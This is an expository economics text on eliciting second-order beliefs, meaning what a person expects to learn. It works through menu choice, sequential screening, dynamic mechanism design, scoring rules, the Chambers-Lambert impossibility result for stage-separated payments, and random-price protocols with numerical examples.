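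The ranking also shows which of two people expects to learn more. One person has more preference for flexibility than another if, whenever the first would rather commit to a single security than keep a menu, the second would too. Dillenberger and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the first person's second-order belief has the same mean as the second's but is more spread out. Agent D has more preference for flexibility than Agent C in this sense, because D's belief comes from splitting C's posterior of 0.2 into 0 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, and C's posterior of 0.8 into 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. For many pairs of people, neither belief is a spread of the other, so this comparison does not order them.

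The amount a person will pay for one more option is not a reliable measure of how much they expect to learn. Suppose Agents A and B each already have the later choice between the two $10 bets, and the elicitor offers to add a sure $7.50 to that menu. Agent A would pay up to $2.50 for the addition, but it is worth nothing to Agent B, who will know which bet wins when he chooses.

To capture gradual learning, Dillenberger and colleagues attach to each menu a date by which the person must choose from it. His ranking of dated menus identifies the distribution of his posteriors at every date, but not his whole belief tree. In the earlier example, the agent's first signal tells him only whether the second will move him from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55, or to 0.1 or 0.9. If all four posteriors are equally likely beforehand, he has the same distribution of posteriors at each date as an agent who learns nothing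 from the first signal and expects the same four posteriors from the second. The two agents therefore rank all dated menus alike.

The two agents choose differently from a menu of menus. After the first signal, each must choose between $6 for certain and the right to pick one of the $10 bets after the second signal. The agent who knows how far his belief will move takes the $6 if the move is small and keeps the right, then worth $9, if it is large, for an average of $7.50. The other agent must decide without knowing, and he keeps the right because it is worth $7.25 to him. Norio Takeoka had already studied choices between menus of menus in 2007, and they matter whenever an elicitor wants to learn the whole tree.

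### Reading information from choice frequencies

Jay Lu's *Random Choice and Private Information* (2016) uses data on how often a person picks each item from a given menu, rather than on which menu he chooses. The person picks after receiving a signal that the observer cannot see. The frequencies may come from one person over many occasions or, as Chambers and Lambert note, from a population. Lu gives the conditions under which the frequencies are consistent with someone who updates on private information and then picks the best item. He also shows that the frequencies from all menus together identify the distribution of posteriors.

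Suppose many people with the same information structure have just taken the test, and each can choose between the ticket that pays $1 for a pass and a sure payment B. They take the sure payment when their posterior is below B, so the fraction who take it is the probability of a posterior below B. This probability is also the slope in the earlier table. An observer can therefore calculate what a menu should be worth in advance from how people later choose, or calculate how they should later choose from what menus are worth in advance.

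The two numbers agree only if people foresee correctly what they will learn, because choices between menus reflect what someone expected to learn and later choices reflect what he did learn. A subject who pays a great deal to keep his options open and then nearly always picks the same one has overestimated how informative the signal would be. Estimating Lu's choice frequencies takes many comparable occasions, though, and an elicitor who deals with one forecaster about one Saturday has only one.

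### Tickets with refunds

A refundable airline ticket lets the buyer decide later whether to fly, and travellers who don't yet know their plans will pay more for it. In *Sequential Screening*, a 1998 working paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2000, Courty and Li ask how a monopolist should design such tickets.

In their example, half of all potential buyers are leisure travellers, who value a flight at $600 for sure. The other half are business travellers, who are equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing and only find out later. Flying one more passenger costs almost nothing. If the airline waits until all travellers know their plans, its best single price is $600. It can instead sell two types of ticket in advance, one for $600 with no refund and one for $1,000 with a full refund. A business traveller expects to lose $100 on the cheaper ticket, since he pays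 $600 for a flight worth $500 on average, and he breaks even on the refundable one. Leisure travellers break even on both, and the example assumes that they buy the cheaper ticket.

| Traveller | Share of buyers | Net payment at a single late price | Net payment with two advance tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 1/2 | $600 | $600 |
| Business, trip goes ahead | 1/4 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Business, trip cancelled | 1/4 | $0 | $0 |
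| Average per potential buyer | | $450 | $550 |

The airline's profit rises by 22% if we ignore the small cost of flying. Courty and Li give a larger gain of one third, from almost $600 to almost $800 per traveller, but these totals do not follow from the shares they state. The figures would be right per passenger flown if there were two business travellers for each leisure traveller, because equal numbers of each would then fly. Even after this correction, the two tickets earn more than any single late price and leave travellers with no surplus.

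The general model has the same form as the menu with a ticket and a sure payment. A traveller who pays a price a in advance for a ticket with refund k will fly if his value v turns out to exceed k, so the ticket is worth E[max(k, v)] − a. Spreading out v without changing its mean never lowers this amount, so a traveller with more uncertain plans values every refundable ticket at least as much as a traveller with the same average value and less uncertainty does.

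A refund that suits leisure travellers may tempt business travellers to buy the cheaper leisure ticket. The optimal refund for business travellers equals the airline's cost of flying them, so they fly exactly when the trip is worth more to them than it costs the airline. To make the leisure ticket less attractive to business travellers, the airline sets its refund above or below that cost. With a very low refund, leisure travellers nearly always fly, and with a very high one they nearly always take the money. Near either extreme, being able to decide later adds little to the ticket's value for a business traveller. Courty and Li find that low refunds tend to be best when flying is cheap and high ones when it is expensive, provided that the difference between the two groups' gains from the leisure ticket has a single peak as the refund varies. With a low refund, some leisure travellers fly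 even though the flight costs the airline more than it is worth to them.

### Reporting at every stage

Instead of choosing a ticket and later deciding whether to fly, a traveller could report first how uncertain his plans are and then what the trip is worth to him. Roger Myerson showed in *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) that a designer can consider only arrangements based on reports. Whatever people could achieve under a more complicated arrangement, they can also achieve in an equilibrium where they honestly and confidentially tell a mediator each new piece of private information as it arrives and follow the mediator's confidential recommendations.

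This revelation principle holds because the mediator recommends to each person what someone with his reported information would have done under the original arrangement. A person who lies to the mediator gets the result of following the plan of someone with different information. He could have followed that plan originally and chose not to, so lying does not help him. Requiring honest reports therefore does not limit what a designer can achieve. The principle does not show which payments to use, and it makes honesty a best response but not necessarily the only one.

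*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) surveys a later literature on how to find the payments. In one of its examples, a single object can go to one of two bidders, now or next period. The object is worth 0.5 to the first bidder. The second bidder will learn next period whether it is worth 1 or nothing to her, and she privately knows the chance of each. Suppose that chance is 0.5 and that a payoff next period counts for 0.9 of one today. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675 to the two together, compared with 0.5 from an immediate award. The designer sets the second bidder's payments so that her expected gain equals what her presence adds, 0.675 − 0.5 = 0.175. Her gain is the joint total minus an amount she cannot affect, so she wants to maximize the total, which she does by reporting honestly at both dates.

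Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka gave general conditions for honest reporting in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach* (2014). In their model an agent learns something new in each period and reports it, and decisions and payments depend on all the reports so far. They derive a formula for how his expected gain must vary with what he knows at the start if honesty is optimal. The formula adds up the effects of that knowledge on his gains at every date, weighting each by an impulse response, which measures how much of a change in today's information carries forward. If half of a gym member's enthusiasm lasts from one month to the next, an extra $1 of value today means an extra 50 cents next month and 25 cents the month after. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that a seller who maximises revenue therefore distorts later decisions less and less, because the buyer's initial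 private information becomes less and less relevant to them.

The formula is necessary for honesty but not sufficient, so Pavan and his coauthors add a condition on how decisions respond to reports. They also show that if an agent's future depends on his past only through his present information, honesty is still optimal for him after he has lied, because he faces the same problem as an honest agent with the same present information and record of reports.

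That argument works only if an honest agent could be in the same position, and in belief elicitation there may be no such agent. Suppose the agent said before the test that his posterior would be 0.9 or 0.3, and it turns out to be 0.5. An honest agent who made that report could not have a posterior of 0.5, so conditions on honest agents alone don't determine what this agent will report next. Chambers and Lambert require honesty to be his only best response even after a false first report.

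### Selling a good and buying a belief

In the models of tickets and auctions, the private information is what the agent gains from a good or a decision. The seller never observes what a flight is worth to a traveller, so his payments cannot depend on it. She doesn't need to observe it, because travellers choose between the flight and a refund according to what the flight is worth to them, so someone whose meeting has been cancelled would take the refund.

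A weather forecaster has no stake in whether the elicitor goes skiing, so her decision gives him no reason to reveal what he knows about snow. But everyone will see on Saturday whether it has snowed, so she can give him a stake by making his payment depend on it. A ticket that pays $1 if it snows is worth P dollars to him, where P is his probability of snow. The elicitor is like a seller who can design her goods so that how much he values them reveals his beliefs.

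The airline in the example uses two tickets to separate two types of traveller, and it does not mind that leisure travellers are indifferent between them. The elicitor also has a stricter aim. She wants a separate report from every agent with a different second-order belief, and she wants each agent to lose by giving any other report, which no short list of offers can achieve.

### More choices than an experiment can pay for

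All the identification results assume a complete record. Dillenberger and colleagues need the person's ranking of every menu, and Lu needs choice frequencies from every menu. In the pass-or-fail case, menus with one ticket and one sure payment are enough, but B can still take infinitely many values.

Using only a few values of B does not fully reveal what an agent expects to learn. Suppose the elicitor finds out exactly what the menu is worth to an agent when B is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The agent who expects a posterior of 0.9 or 0.3 answers 0.60, 0.70 and 0.825. An agent with the same prior of 0.6 who expects a posterior of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, gives the same three answers. Yet he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will be certain he passed, while the first agent expects never to go above 0.9. More values of B would separate these two agents, but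 no finite list separates every pair. An experimenter may be content with an approximation, but each exact answer would still take many offers of sure payments, because accepting or refusing one shows only whether the menu is worth more or less than that amount.

The elicitor also has to pay for the choices if she wants them to be honest, but paying for all of them can change what the agent chooses. Suppose an agent ends with a posterior of 0.6 and may choose between the two $10 bets twice, with both choices paid. If his satisfaction grows with the square root of his money, he bets once on a pass and once on a fail, because he prefers a certain $10 to a 0.6 chance of $20. His choices then look like those of someone with no opinion. Chambers and Lambert call an experiment with infinitely many choices "a conceptual impossibility". They get around this with Allais's random selection. The agent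 reports his second-order belief once, and that report determines every choice in the collection. The elicitor then draws one choice at random and pays only for that one.

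## Why two one-period payments fail when they are added together

An elicitor who wants the agent's second-order belief before the test and his posterior after it might add two familiar payments together. The first is a quadratic score, paid once the grade is out, that rewards an honest posterior. The second treats the reported posterior as an outcome and scores the second-order belief he reported earlier against it. Each score is strictly proper on its own, but their sum is not, because the agent chooses the posterior report against which his earlier report is scored.

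### A score for a whole distribution

The early forecast is a distribution over posteriors from 0 to 1, so the elicitor needs a scoring rule for distributions. *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1973) built one from scores for single events. Matheson and Winkler were dissatisfied with the existing rules for continuous quantities because the score depended heavily on the probability density at the exact value that occurred. A forecaster who had put most of his probability just beside that value got no credit for being close.

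To apply their rule here, let F(z) be the probability the agent gives, before the test, to ending with a posterior of at most z. Let q be the posterior he later reports. For any single threshold z, "q is at most z" is an ordinary event, and the elicitor can charge him the squared error of the probability he gave it. Adding up the charges over all thresholds gives a total loss of

∫ (F(z) − 1{q ≤ z})² dz,

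where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and 1{q ≤ z} equals 1 if q is at most z and 0 otherwise. Matheson and Winkler preferred charging for every threshold to drawing one at random. They published the rule in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976). Its usual name today is the continuous ranked probability score, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists it among the strictly proper rules.

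Suppose a forecaster announces R while his true belief is F. His expected loss is then the sum of two parts:

∫ (R(z) − F(z))² dz + ∫ F(z)(1 − F(z)) dz.

The first part is zero if he is honest and positive otherwise. The second part measures how spread out his true belief is, regardless of what he announces. Matheson and Winkler described it as rewarding "expertise or sharpness". A weather forecaster can reduce it only by learning more about the weather, but an agent who forecasts his own reports can also reduce it by making those reports less varied.

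### Forecasting someone else's belief

The two-score design works well when two different people make the two reports. Manski and Neri (2013), in *First- and second-order subjective expectations in strategic decision-making*, used it in a game of Hide-and-Seek. They asked players for their own probabilities and for their beliefs about another player's probabilities. As Chambers and Lambert describe the payments, one player earned a Brier score for his own belief, and the other earned a sum of Brier scores for his forecast of that belief. The second player cannot change what the first one reports, so to him that report is an outcome like any other. If he trusts the first player to be honest, his forecast of the report is also his forecast of the belief.

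The example of the agent who expects a posterior of 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances, shows what changes when the two players are the same person. Suppose first that a friend who knows these chances forecasts the posterior that the agent will report. In an honest forecast, F(z) is 0.5 at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, so the friend loses 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 whichever posterior the agent reports. If the friend instead claims to be certain that the report will be 0.6, the loss is the distance between 0.6 and the actual report. That distance is 0.3 in both cases, so lying doubles the friend's loss.

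If the agent makes the forecast himself, he too can announce that his posterior will certainly be 0.6, then make the forecast come true by reporting 0.6 after the test. This reduces his loss on the forecast from 0.15 to zero. Reporting the false posterior lowers his quadratic score by 0.3² = 0.09, so he ends up 0.06 better off than if he had reported honestly.

He can do slightly better still. Suppose he forecasts that he will report 0.6 − d or 0.6 + d with equal probability, and then does so. The forecast costs him 0.25 × 2d, and the later reports cost him (0.3 − d)². The sum is smallest at d = 0.05, where it is 0.0875. He therefore forecasts posteriors of 0.55 and 0.65, and if the test feels easy he reports 0.65 while believing 0.9. His later report is consistent with his forecast, so the elicitor calculates a variance of 0.0025 for his posteriors, when the true figure is 0.09, and concludes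 that he expected to learn almost nothing from taking the test.

This agent has no reason to lie after the test if his forecast before it was honest. He then loses 0.15 on the forecast for any posterior he reports from 0.3 to 0.9, so misreporting the posterior would cost him money without reducing that loss. He can therefore gain from lying only if he starts with the forecast. Other agents would misreport their posteriors even after an honest forecast.

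### An agent who might end up anywhere

Suppose an agent considers every posterior from 0 to 1 equally likely, so his honest forecast is F(z) = z. After the test, his true posterior is p and he reports q.

With the honest forecast on record, the loss at each threshold below q is z², and at each threshold above q it is (1 − z)². Adding these up gives

q³/3 + (1 − q)³/3 = 1/12 + (q − 1/2)².

The forecast therefore costs him least if he reports 0.5. On the quadratic score, a report of q costs him (q − p)² more than the truth, and the calculations below count only this extra loss. He therefore wants to minimise

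(q − p)² + (q − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The best q lies halfway between his true posterior and 0.5. If he believes 0.8, he reports 0.65.

An agent who sees this coming can do better by changing the forecast as well. Whatever reports he plans to make, his best forecast is the true distribution of those reports, since the score for the forecast is strictly proper. The forecast then costs him only its spread, which equals half the average distance between two independent draws from it. (A threshold separates the two draws with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)), and the thresholds that separate them cover exactly the distance between them.)

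He should also never plan a lower report for a higher posterior. Swapping the two reports would leave their distribution unchanged and bring them closer to what he believes. The report he makes at a posterior of p is therefore the larger of two draws with probability p and the smaller with probability 1 − p, which means that it adds q(2p − 1) to half the average distance. His loss at that posterior is

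(q − p)² + q(2p − 1) = (q − 1/2)² + p² − 1/4.

The terms that contain both q and p cancel. Whatever he believes after the test, his best report is 0.5, and his best forecast is that he will certainly report 0.5. His whole loss is the average of p² − 1/4 over all posteriors, which is 1/12.

| Forecast before the test | Report after the test | Loss on the forecast | Loss on the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
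| All posteriors equally likely | True posterior | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| All posteriors equally likely | Halfway between true posterior and 0.5 | 5/48 | 1/48 | 1/8 |
| 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Honest reporting costs the agent twice as much as giving uninformative reports at both dates. The elicitor learns only the agent's prior, even though the agent expected to learn a great deal from the test.

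An agent could end up there without planning to, just by trying to forecast his own reports well. Suppose he takes a long series of such tests and, before each one, forecasts the same range of reports he gave last time. On the first test he forecasts 0 to 1, then shades his reports halfway towards 0.5, so they fall between 0.25 and 0.75. He forecasts that range for the second test. Missing a narrower forecast costs him more, so he shades his reports further, into the middle third of the scale. On the third test they fall between 0.375 and 0.625. His report for a posterior of 0.8 goes from 0.65 to 0.60 to 0.575, and the range keeps shrinking towards 0.5.

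### Why another pair of scores does not help

The quadratic and Matheson-Winkler scores are only one choice, and an elicitor might hope to find a better match. Chambers and Lambert prove that there is none. Their result covers every stage-separated payment, meaning a sum

Π₁(F, q) + Π₂(q, x),

where Π₁ compares the early report F with the later report q, and Π₂ compares the later report with the outcome x. No such sum is strategyproof.

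In the uniform example, suppose the agent honestly forecast 0.5, now believes 0.8, and considers reporting 0.79. This lie lowers his expected quadratic score by 0.01² = 0.0001, but it raises his forecast's score by 0.3² − 0.29² = 0.0059 because his report is closer to the forecast. The quadratic score is highest at an honest report, where its curve is flat, so the loss from a small lie grows with the square of the lie's size. The forecast's score is generally not flat there, so the gain grows in proportion to the lie's size. A small enough lie therefore raises the agent's total payment, however heavily the elicitor weights the later score.

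Using a later score whose value curve V has sharp corners does not solve the problem. A lie that crosses a corner costs more, but a convex curve can have corners at only countably many points, so nearly all posteriors remain unprotected. The proof also does not assume that V is smooth, so it applies to curves with corners.

The proof starts after the test. Consider the pass-or-fail case and fix any early report F. An agent who now believes p and reports q expects

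Π₁(F, q) + p Π₂(q, 1) + (1 − p) Π₂(q, 0).

For a fixed later report q, his expected payment is a straight line in p with slope Π₂(q, 1) − Π₂(q, 0). The early report affects the line's height but not its slope, because Π₁ is the same whether he passes or fails. If honesty is always best after the test, the line for each q touches the curve of his best expected payment at p = q. The curve's slope at q is therefore Π₂(q, 1) − Π₂(q, 0), whatever he reported earlier.

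Two curves with the same slope everywhere can differ only by a constant. So the agent's best expected payment after the test must have the form V(p) + c(F), where V is the same for all early reports and c(F) is a fixed bonus for reporting F.

Before the test, the agent expects to receive the average of V over his possible posteriors, plus the bonus c(F) for reporting F. His report changes only the bonus, and the bonus doesn't depend on what he believes, so every agent picks the report with the largest bonus. If all bonuses are equal, he is indifferent between telling the truth about his early belief and lying.

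With more than two outcomes, Chambers and Lambert replace slopes with subgradients, which describe the flat surfaces that touch a convex surface from below. All the value functions share the same subgradients, so integrating them along the straight line between any two beliefs again shows that the functions differ by constants. The impossibility extends to any number of periods.

The form V(p) + c(F) also restricts the first payment. For later reports to stay honest, Π₁(F, q) must be the sum of a term that depends only on F and a term that depends only on q. Such a payment cannot serve its purpose of rewarding the agent for a forecast that fits his later report.

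The proof also depends little on strategyproofness requiring honesty even after a false first report. Suppose the elicitor requires only that agents who have been honest so far stay honest, and deals only with agents who assign positive density to every range of posteriors. An agent who honestly reported F would then report truthfully at almost every posterior. An agent who falsely reported F would do the same, because after the test, two agents with the same posterior and the same first report face the same payments. The slopes are therefore again the same for all first reports, and the rest of the proof follows.

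Tossing a coin to decide which of the two scores to pay doesn't fix the problem either, although Allais's device of paying for one randomly drawn choice works elsewhere. If the elicitor tosses the coin after the agent's later report, he expects half the sum of the two scores, so his incentives are the same. If she tosses it before that report and it selects the forecast's score, his report after the test affects only how good his forecast looks.

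### Karni's mechanisms

The economist Edi Karni proposed mechanisms with this two-part structure for a somewhat different purpose, measuring people's beliefs about sets of prior or posterior probabilities. Karni published *A Mechanism for Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs and the Inclination to Choose* in 2018 and a sequel in 2020.

The sets of priors come from people who don't hold a single probability. Someone might say that his chance of passing is between 0.4 and 0.7 and be unable to narrow it down. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. If he has to choose between a ticket that pays $1 for a pass and a sure 50 cents, the range doesn't determine his choice, though he may lean one way. A distribution over the range can express how strongly he leans, which is the "inclination to choose" in Karni's title. *Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs* (Bose and Daripa, 2017) also uses "second-order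 belief" to mean a distribution over a set of priors. A second-order belief in this sense describes present indecision, whereas the agent in the pass-or-fail example has one definite prior and is uncertain only about what he will learn.

Karni's work on sets of posteriors overlaps with that of Chambers and Lambert, who call his papers elegant but object to the incentives. They point out that his payoff rule adds a Matheson-Winkler score to a quadratic score. The rule is therefore stage-separated, and they conclude that the subject would manipulate the later reports.

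Karni presents his scheme as a revealed-preference procedure, which infers beliefs from choices. A subject who makes a choice doesn't name a posterior that he could misstate, but his choice can be distorted in the same way. Suppose the agent with the uniform forecast believes 0.8 after the test and is offered two tickets that each pay $1 for a pass, or a sure 75 cents in place of each. (Two tickets make the stakes match the quadratic score.) The tickets are worth 10 cents more to him than the cash, but his forecast gave a 0.75 probability that he would prefer the cash at this price. If he takes the tickets, he loses 0.75² = 0.5625 on that forecast, compared with 0.25² = 0.0625 if he takes the cash. Taking the cash therefore gives up 10 cents to save 50. The same calculation at other prices shows that he takes the cash whenever it is above 65 cents a ticket, just as someone who believed 0.65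 would do without the forecast.

The objection is therefore correct for an agent with one prior who expects private information. It is harder to judge for a person with a range of priors. Before the test, he may think of his later leaning as something he will discover rather than decide. He would then be in much the same position as a player forecasting someone else, and the early score would give him an incentive to forecast honestly. But when he chooses, the score still pays him to act as he predicted. Whether that payment would decide a choice he cannot otherwise settle depends on how such people resolve their indecision, and theories of Knightian uncertainty differ on this.

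Chambers and Lambert also suggest a more favourable reading of Karni's work, in which the second-stage payoffs are much larger than the first-stage ones. As the second-stage payoffs grow relative to the first, the agent's reports approach his true beliefs. If the quadratic score in the uniform example is multiplied by k, an agent who forecast honestly has a best later report of (kp + 0.5)/(k + 1). If he plans both reports together, his best later report is p − (p − 0.5)/k, and he forecasts a correspondingly narrower range.

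| Weight k on the later score | Report for 0.8 after an honest forecast | Report for 0.8 in the best plan | Range forecast in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.5 only |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.005 to 0.995 |

Weighting the later score ten times as heavily as the early one already brings the report within 0.03 of the truth, which many experimenters would accept, given how imprecisely people report probabilities anyway. A larger weight reduces the error further, though never to zero, but an elicitor with a fixed budget then has to shrink the early score. Suppose the two weights must add up to 1. An agent who carelessly forecasts that his posterior will be 0.5 for certain, and then reports his posterior honestly, loses 1/12 more on an unscaled forecast score than if he had forecast honestly. If the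 later score is weighted a hundred times as heavily, he loses less than a thousandth of a unit. The elicitor gets a nearly accurate posterior, but the agent has almost no reason to think about his second-order belief, which the early score was added to elicit.

If the elicitor were sure that the agent had worked out the best plan, she could correct for it. At a tenfold weight, she would see a forecast range of 0.05 to 0.95 and a report of 0.77. Stretching both away from 0.5 by a factor of 10/9 recovers the true range of 0 to 1 and the true posterior of 0.8. At equal weights, this correction is impossible because every report is 0.5. Even at the higher weight, it works only if the agent finds the optimal lie, which is much harder than stating his beliefs. The elicitor could instead collect honest reports and apply the shading herself before scoring them. But the shading depends on the agent's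 forecast, so his payment for the later report would depend on the forecast as well as the outcome, and the payment would no longer be stage-separated.

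## Protocols that work for one private signal (2014 to 2021)

An elicitor can use the agent's early report to decide which offer he gets, instead of scoring it against his later report. The offer's value to him depends on what he learns, so he gains nothing by making his later report match a false early one. Chambers and Lambert apply this idea first to an agent whose second-order belief can be described by two numbers, and then to agents with any second-order belief.

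### Learning the result or learning nothing

Suppose the elicitor knows that taking the test will either tell the agent whether he passed or tell him nothing. The first happens with probability α, and otherwise his belief stays at his prior, p. She wants him to report p and α before the test and his posterior, q, after it.

If she promises to pay the quadratic score 1 − (q − x)² for the later report, then before the test he expects that score to be

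t = 1 − (1 − α)p(1 − p),

because he loses nothing if he learns the result and p(1 − p) on average if he doesn't. Take Agent D from the earlier example, who starts at 0.5 and has a 0.6 chance of learning his result for certain. The score is worth 0.9 to him. If the elicitor offers a fixed sum B in its place, he accepts when B is above 0.9 and refuses when it is below. From this switching point and his prior, she can calculate α as 1 − (1 − 0.9)/0.25 = 0.6.

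She asks him for p and α and calculates the switching point t herself, instead of searching for it offer by offer. She then draws B at random between 0 and 1 and chooses for him. If B exceeds t, she pays him B; otherwise, she pays the quadratic score for q. If Agent D falsely said that he would learn nothing, she would calculate t as 0.75. Whenever B fell between 0.75 and 0.9, he would get B instead of a score worth 0.9.

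Chambers and Lambert add a separate quadratic score for p, which the elicitor pays in either case. Misreporting p strictly lowers the agent's expected score and has no offsetting benefit, since he already wants the elicitor to use the correct t. Once p is reported truthfully, only the true α gives the correct t, unless the agent is certain of the result before the test. In that case he has nothing to learn, so any α gives the same t.

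The elicitor must draw B after the agent's last report, or at least keep it secret until then. If the agent knew that she had drawn 0.95 and would pay him that sum, his posterior would no longer affect his pay. As long as he doesn't know B, he knows that she will score q with probability t, which is at least 0.75.

She can also do without the draw by paying the average over all values of B,

1 − (p − x)² + t(1 − (q − x)²) + (1 − t²)/2.

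The early report now sets the weight t on the later score. The last term falls as t rises, so claiming to expect a more informative test puts more weight on the later score and lowers the fixed payment.

Starting from other scoring rules gives other formulas. In one of them, Chambers and Lambert pay

2(1 + p)m(2qx − q²) − m²(x + p²), where m = α + (1 − α)p.

Here m is the posterior that the agent expects to hold if he passes. After the test, the expected value of 2qx − q² is highest when q is the true posterior. To check the early report, let p₀ and m₀ be the true values of p and m. An agent who plans to be honest later expects a payoff of 2(1 + p)m·p₀m₀ − m²(p₀ + p²). For any reported p, his best m is m₀p₀(1 + p)/(p₀ + p²). Substituting this m gives an expected payoff proportional to (1 + p)²/(p₀ + p²), which peaks at p = p₀, where the best m is m₀. This argument holds for any agent who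 is not already certain of the result.

### A protocol for any second-order belief

When agents might learn only part of the answer, the choice between a quadratic score and a fixed sum cannot always distinguish what they expect to learn. Agent C starts at 0.5 and expects to end at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the quadratic score is worth 0.84 to him. It is worth the same to an agent who also starts at 0.5 but has a 0.36 chance of learning the result and otherwise learns nothing. The values are equal because, for a given prior, the value of the score depends only on the variance of the posteriors.

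Chambers and Lambert therefore replace the score with the simpler menus from which the agent picks, after the test, either a ticket for a pass or a sure payment B. If F is his second-order belief and P his posterior, such a menu is worth

φ(B, F) = E[max(B, P)].

The agent first announces F. The elicitor then draws two numbers, A and B, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and calculates φ(B, F) from the announced F. If A is at least φ(B, F), she pays him A and the protocol ends. Otherwise he keeps the menu, takes the test, and chooses between B and the ticket.

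The table shows what she calculates from three announcements that Agent C might make. Only the first is true.

| Sure payment B | "0.2 or 0.8" | "0.5 for certain" | "0 or 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Suppose he claims that he will learn nothing, and she draws A = 0.6 and B = 0.5. She calculates that the menu is worth 0.50 to him, so she pays him 0.6 instead. But the menu was worth 0.65, because he would have taken the ticket at a posterior of 0.8 and the sure 0.5 at a posterior of 0.2. If he instead claims that he will learn everything, and she draws A = 0.7 and B = 0.5, she leaves him with the menu, which is worth less to him than 0.7.

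### Why only the true belief is optimal

Let F be the agent's true second-order belief and F̃ the one he announces. For a given B, write φ for the menu's true value to him and φ̃ for the value that the elicitor calculates. He gets A whenever A is at least φ̃. Otherwise, which happens with probability φ̃, he gets a menu worth φ. He makes the later choice himself, using what he has really learned, so the menu is worth φ to him whatever he announced. Averaged over A, he expects

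½(1 − φ̃²) + φ̃φ = ½(1 + φ²) − ½(φ̃ − φ)².

Only the last term depends on his announcement. It arises because, if the elicitor's figure is off by g, A falls between the two values with probability g, and the wrong choice then lowers his payoff by g/2 on average.

Averaging over B as well, the expected loss from announcing F̃ is

½ ∫ (φ(B, F̃) − φ(B, F))² dB,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is zero only if the two menu values agree at almost every B. Since φ changes continuously with B, they must then agree at every B.

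As the earlier discussion of menus showed, these values determine the second-order belief, because the slope of φ at B is F(B), the probability of a posterior of at most B. At B = 1 every menu is worth 1, so

φ(B, F) = 1 − ∫ F(z) dz,

where the integral runs from B to 1. (Where F jumps, φ has a corner, and the slope just to the right of the corner gives F.) So any false announcement costs the agent something on average, and the truth is his only best report.

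If Agent C claims that he will learn nothing, the elicitor acts differently in 4.5% of draws and he loses 0.00225 on average. If he claims that he will learn everything, she acts differently in 8% of draws and he loses 0.0037. Both losses are very small compared with the 0.735 he expects from an honest report.

The protocol doesn't need a separate question about the prior. At B = 0 the agent would always take the ticket, so φ(0, F) is his current probability of passing. A false prior therefore also distorts the menu values. If Agent C announced posteriors of 0.3 and 0.9, each 0.1 too high, he would lose about 0.002.

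People cannot state a whole distribution exactly, so Chambers and Lambert suggest simpler ways to report one. The agent might choose a shape from a set of samples, move sliders, or give probabilities for a few ranges of posteriors. They show that if the cumulative probabilities he reports are everywhere within ε of his true ones, he loses at most ε²/2, which is 0.00125 when ε is 0.05. An honest agent therefore loses very little from a limited response format, but he also loses very little by being careless.

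If an agent accepts that the elicitor will choose in his interest, he only has to state his beliefs, and she works out what each menu is worth to him. With direct offers, he would have to judge for himself whether a later choice between a ticket and 50 cents is worth more than 60 cents today.

### Asking for a single value

A single menu value can be enough when the elicitor wants only one feature of the second-order belief. In *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) ask a student what grade he would expect on average if, after the test but before seeing his score, he could choose between a guaranteed B and his actual score. His answer rises with how much he expects to learn from taking the test, just as φ does. The elicitor can pay for an honest answer by drawing only A at random.

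She can use the same approach for questions that she could not answer with a single menu. Suppose she wants to know roughly how likely the agent is to remain undecided, with a posterior close to 0.5. She could ask for the average of a function that is zero for posteriors below 0.4 or above 0.6 and rises linearly from both sides to 1 at 0.5. No single menu's value has this shape, because the value of the best option is always a convex function of the posterior, but the function equals the value of one menu minus the value of another.

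Pęski and Stewart show how to pay for the difference. The agent reports r, his estimate of the average, before his signal arrives, and later picks one security from each menu. If L is the payoff from the security he takes from the first menu and M the payoff from the second, he receives

r(L − M) − r²/2 + 1/2 + 2M.

Without the last term, he would choose the worst security from the second menu, because its payoff would reduce his payment. Adding 2M gives M a weight of 2 − r, which is positive because r is at most 1, so he wants the best security instead. When he makes both later choices honestly, his expected payment is highest if r equals the average that the elicitor wants.

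### One auction inside another

Chambers and Lambert also describe the protocol as an extension of the random-price auction of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) calls widely used in behavioural experiments.

The two-date version has a main auction before the test and a second auction after it. In the main auction, the agent bids for the right to take part in the second. If his bid is at least A, he pays A and wins that right. In the second auction, he bids for the ticket, and if his bid is at least B, he pays B and gets it. To make these payments match the protocol, the elicitor gives him A at the start and B if he wins the main auction. If he loses the main auction, he keeps A, and if he wins it, he has B, which he can keep or spend on the ticket.

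His honest bid in the second auction is his posterior. In the main auction it is φ(B, F), so Agent C should bid 0.50 when B is 0.2, 0.65 when B is 0.5 and 0.80 when B is 0.8. One bid reveals a probability, but the elicitor needs many to recover a second-order belief, because the honest bid in the main auction depends on B. Chambers and Lambert suggest that she ask for a bid in each of a series of main auctions, with B rising gradually from 0 to 1. She then picks one auction at random, draws A, and carries out only that auction.

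### Getting the posterior as well

So far, the agent who keeps the menu reveals only whether his posterior is above or below B. To learn the posterior itself, the elicitor asks him to report it as q and makes the later choice for him too. She gives him the ticket if q is above B and the sure payment otherwise.

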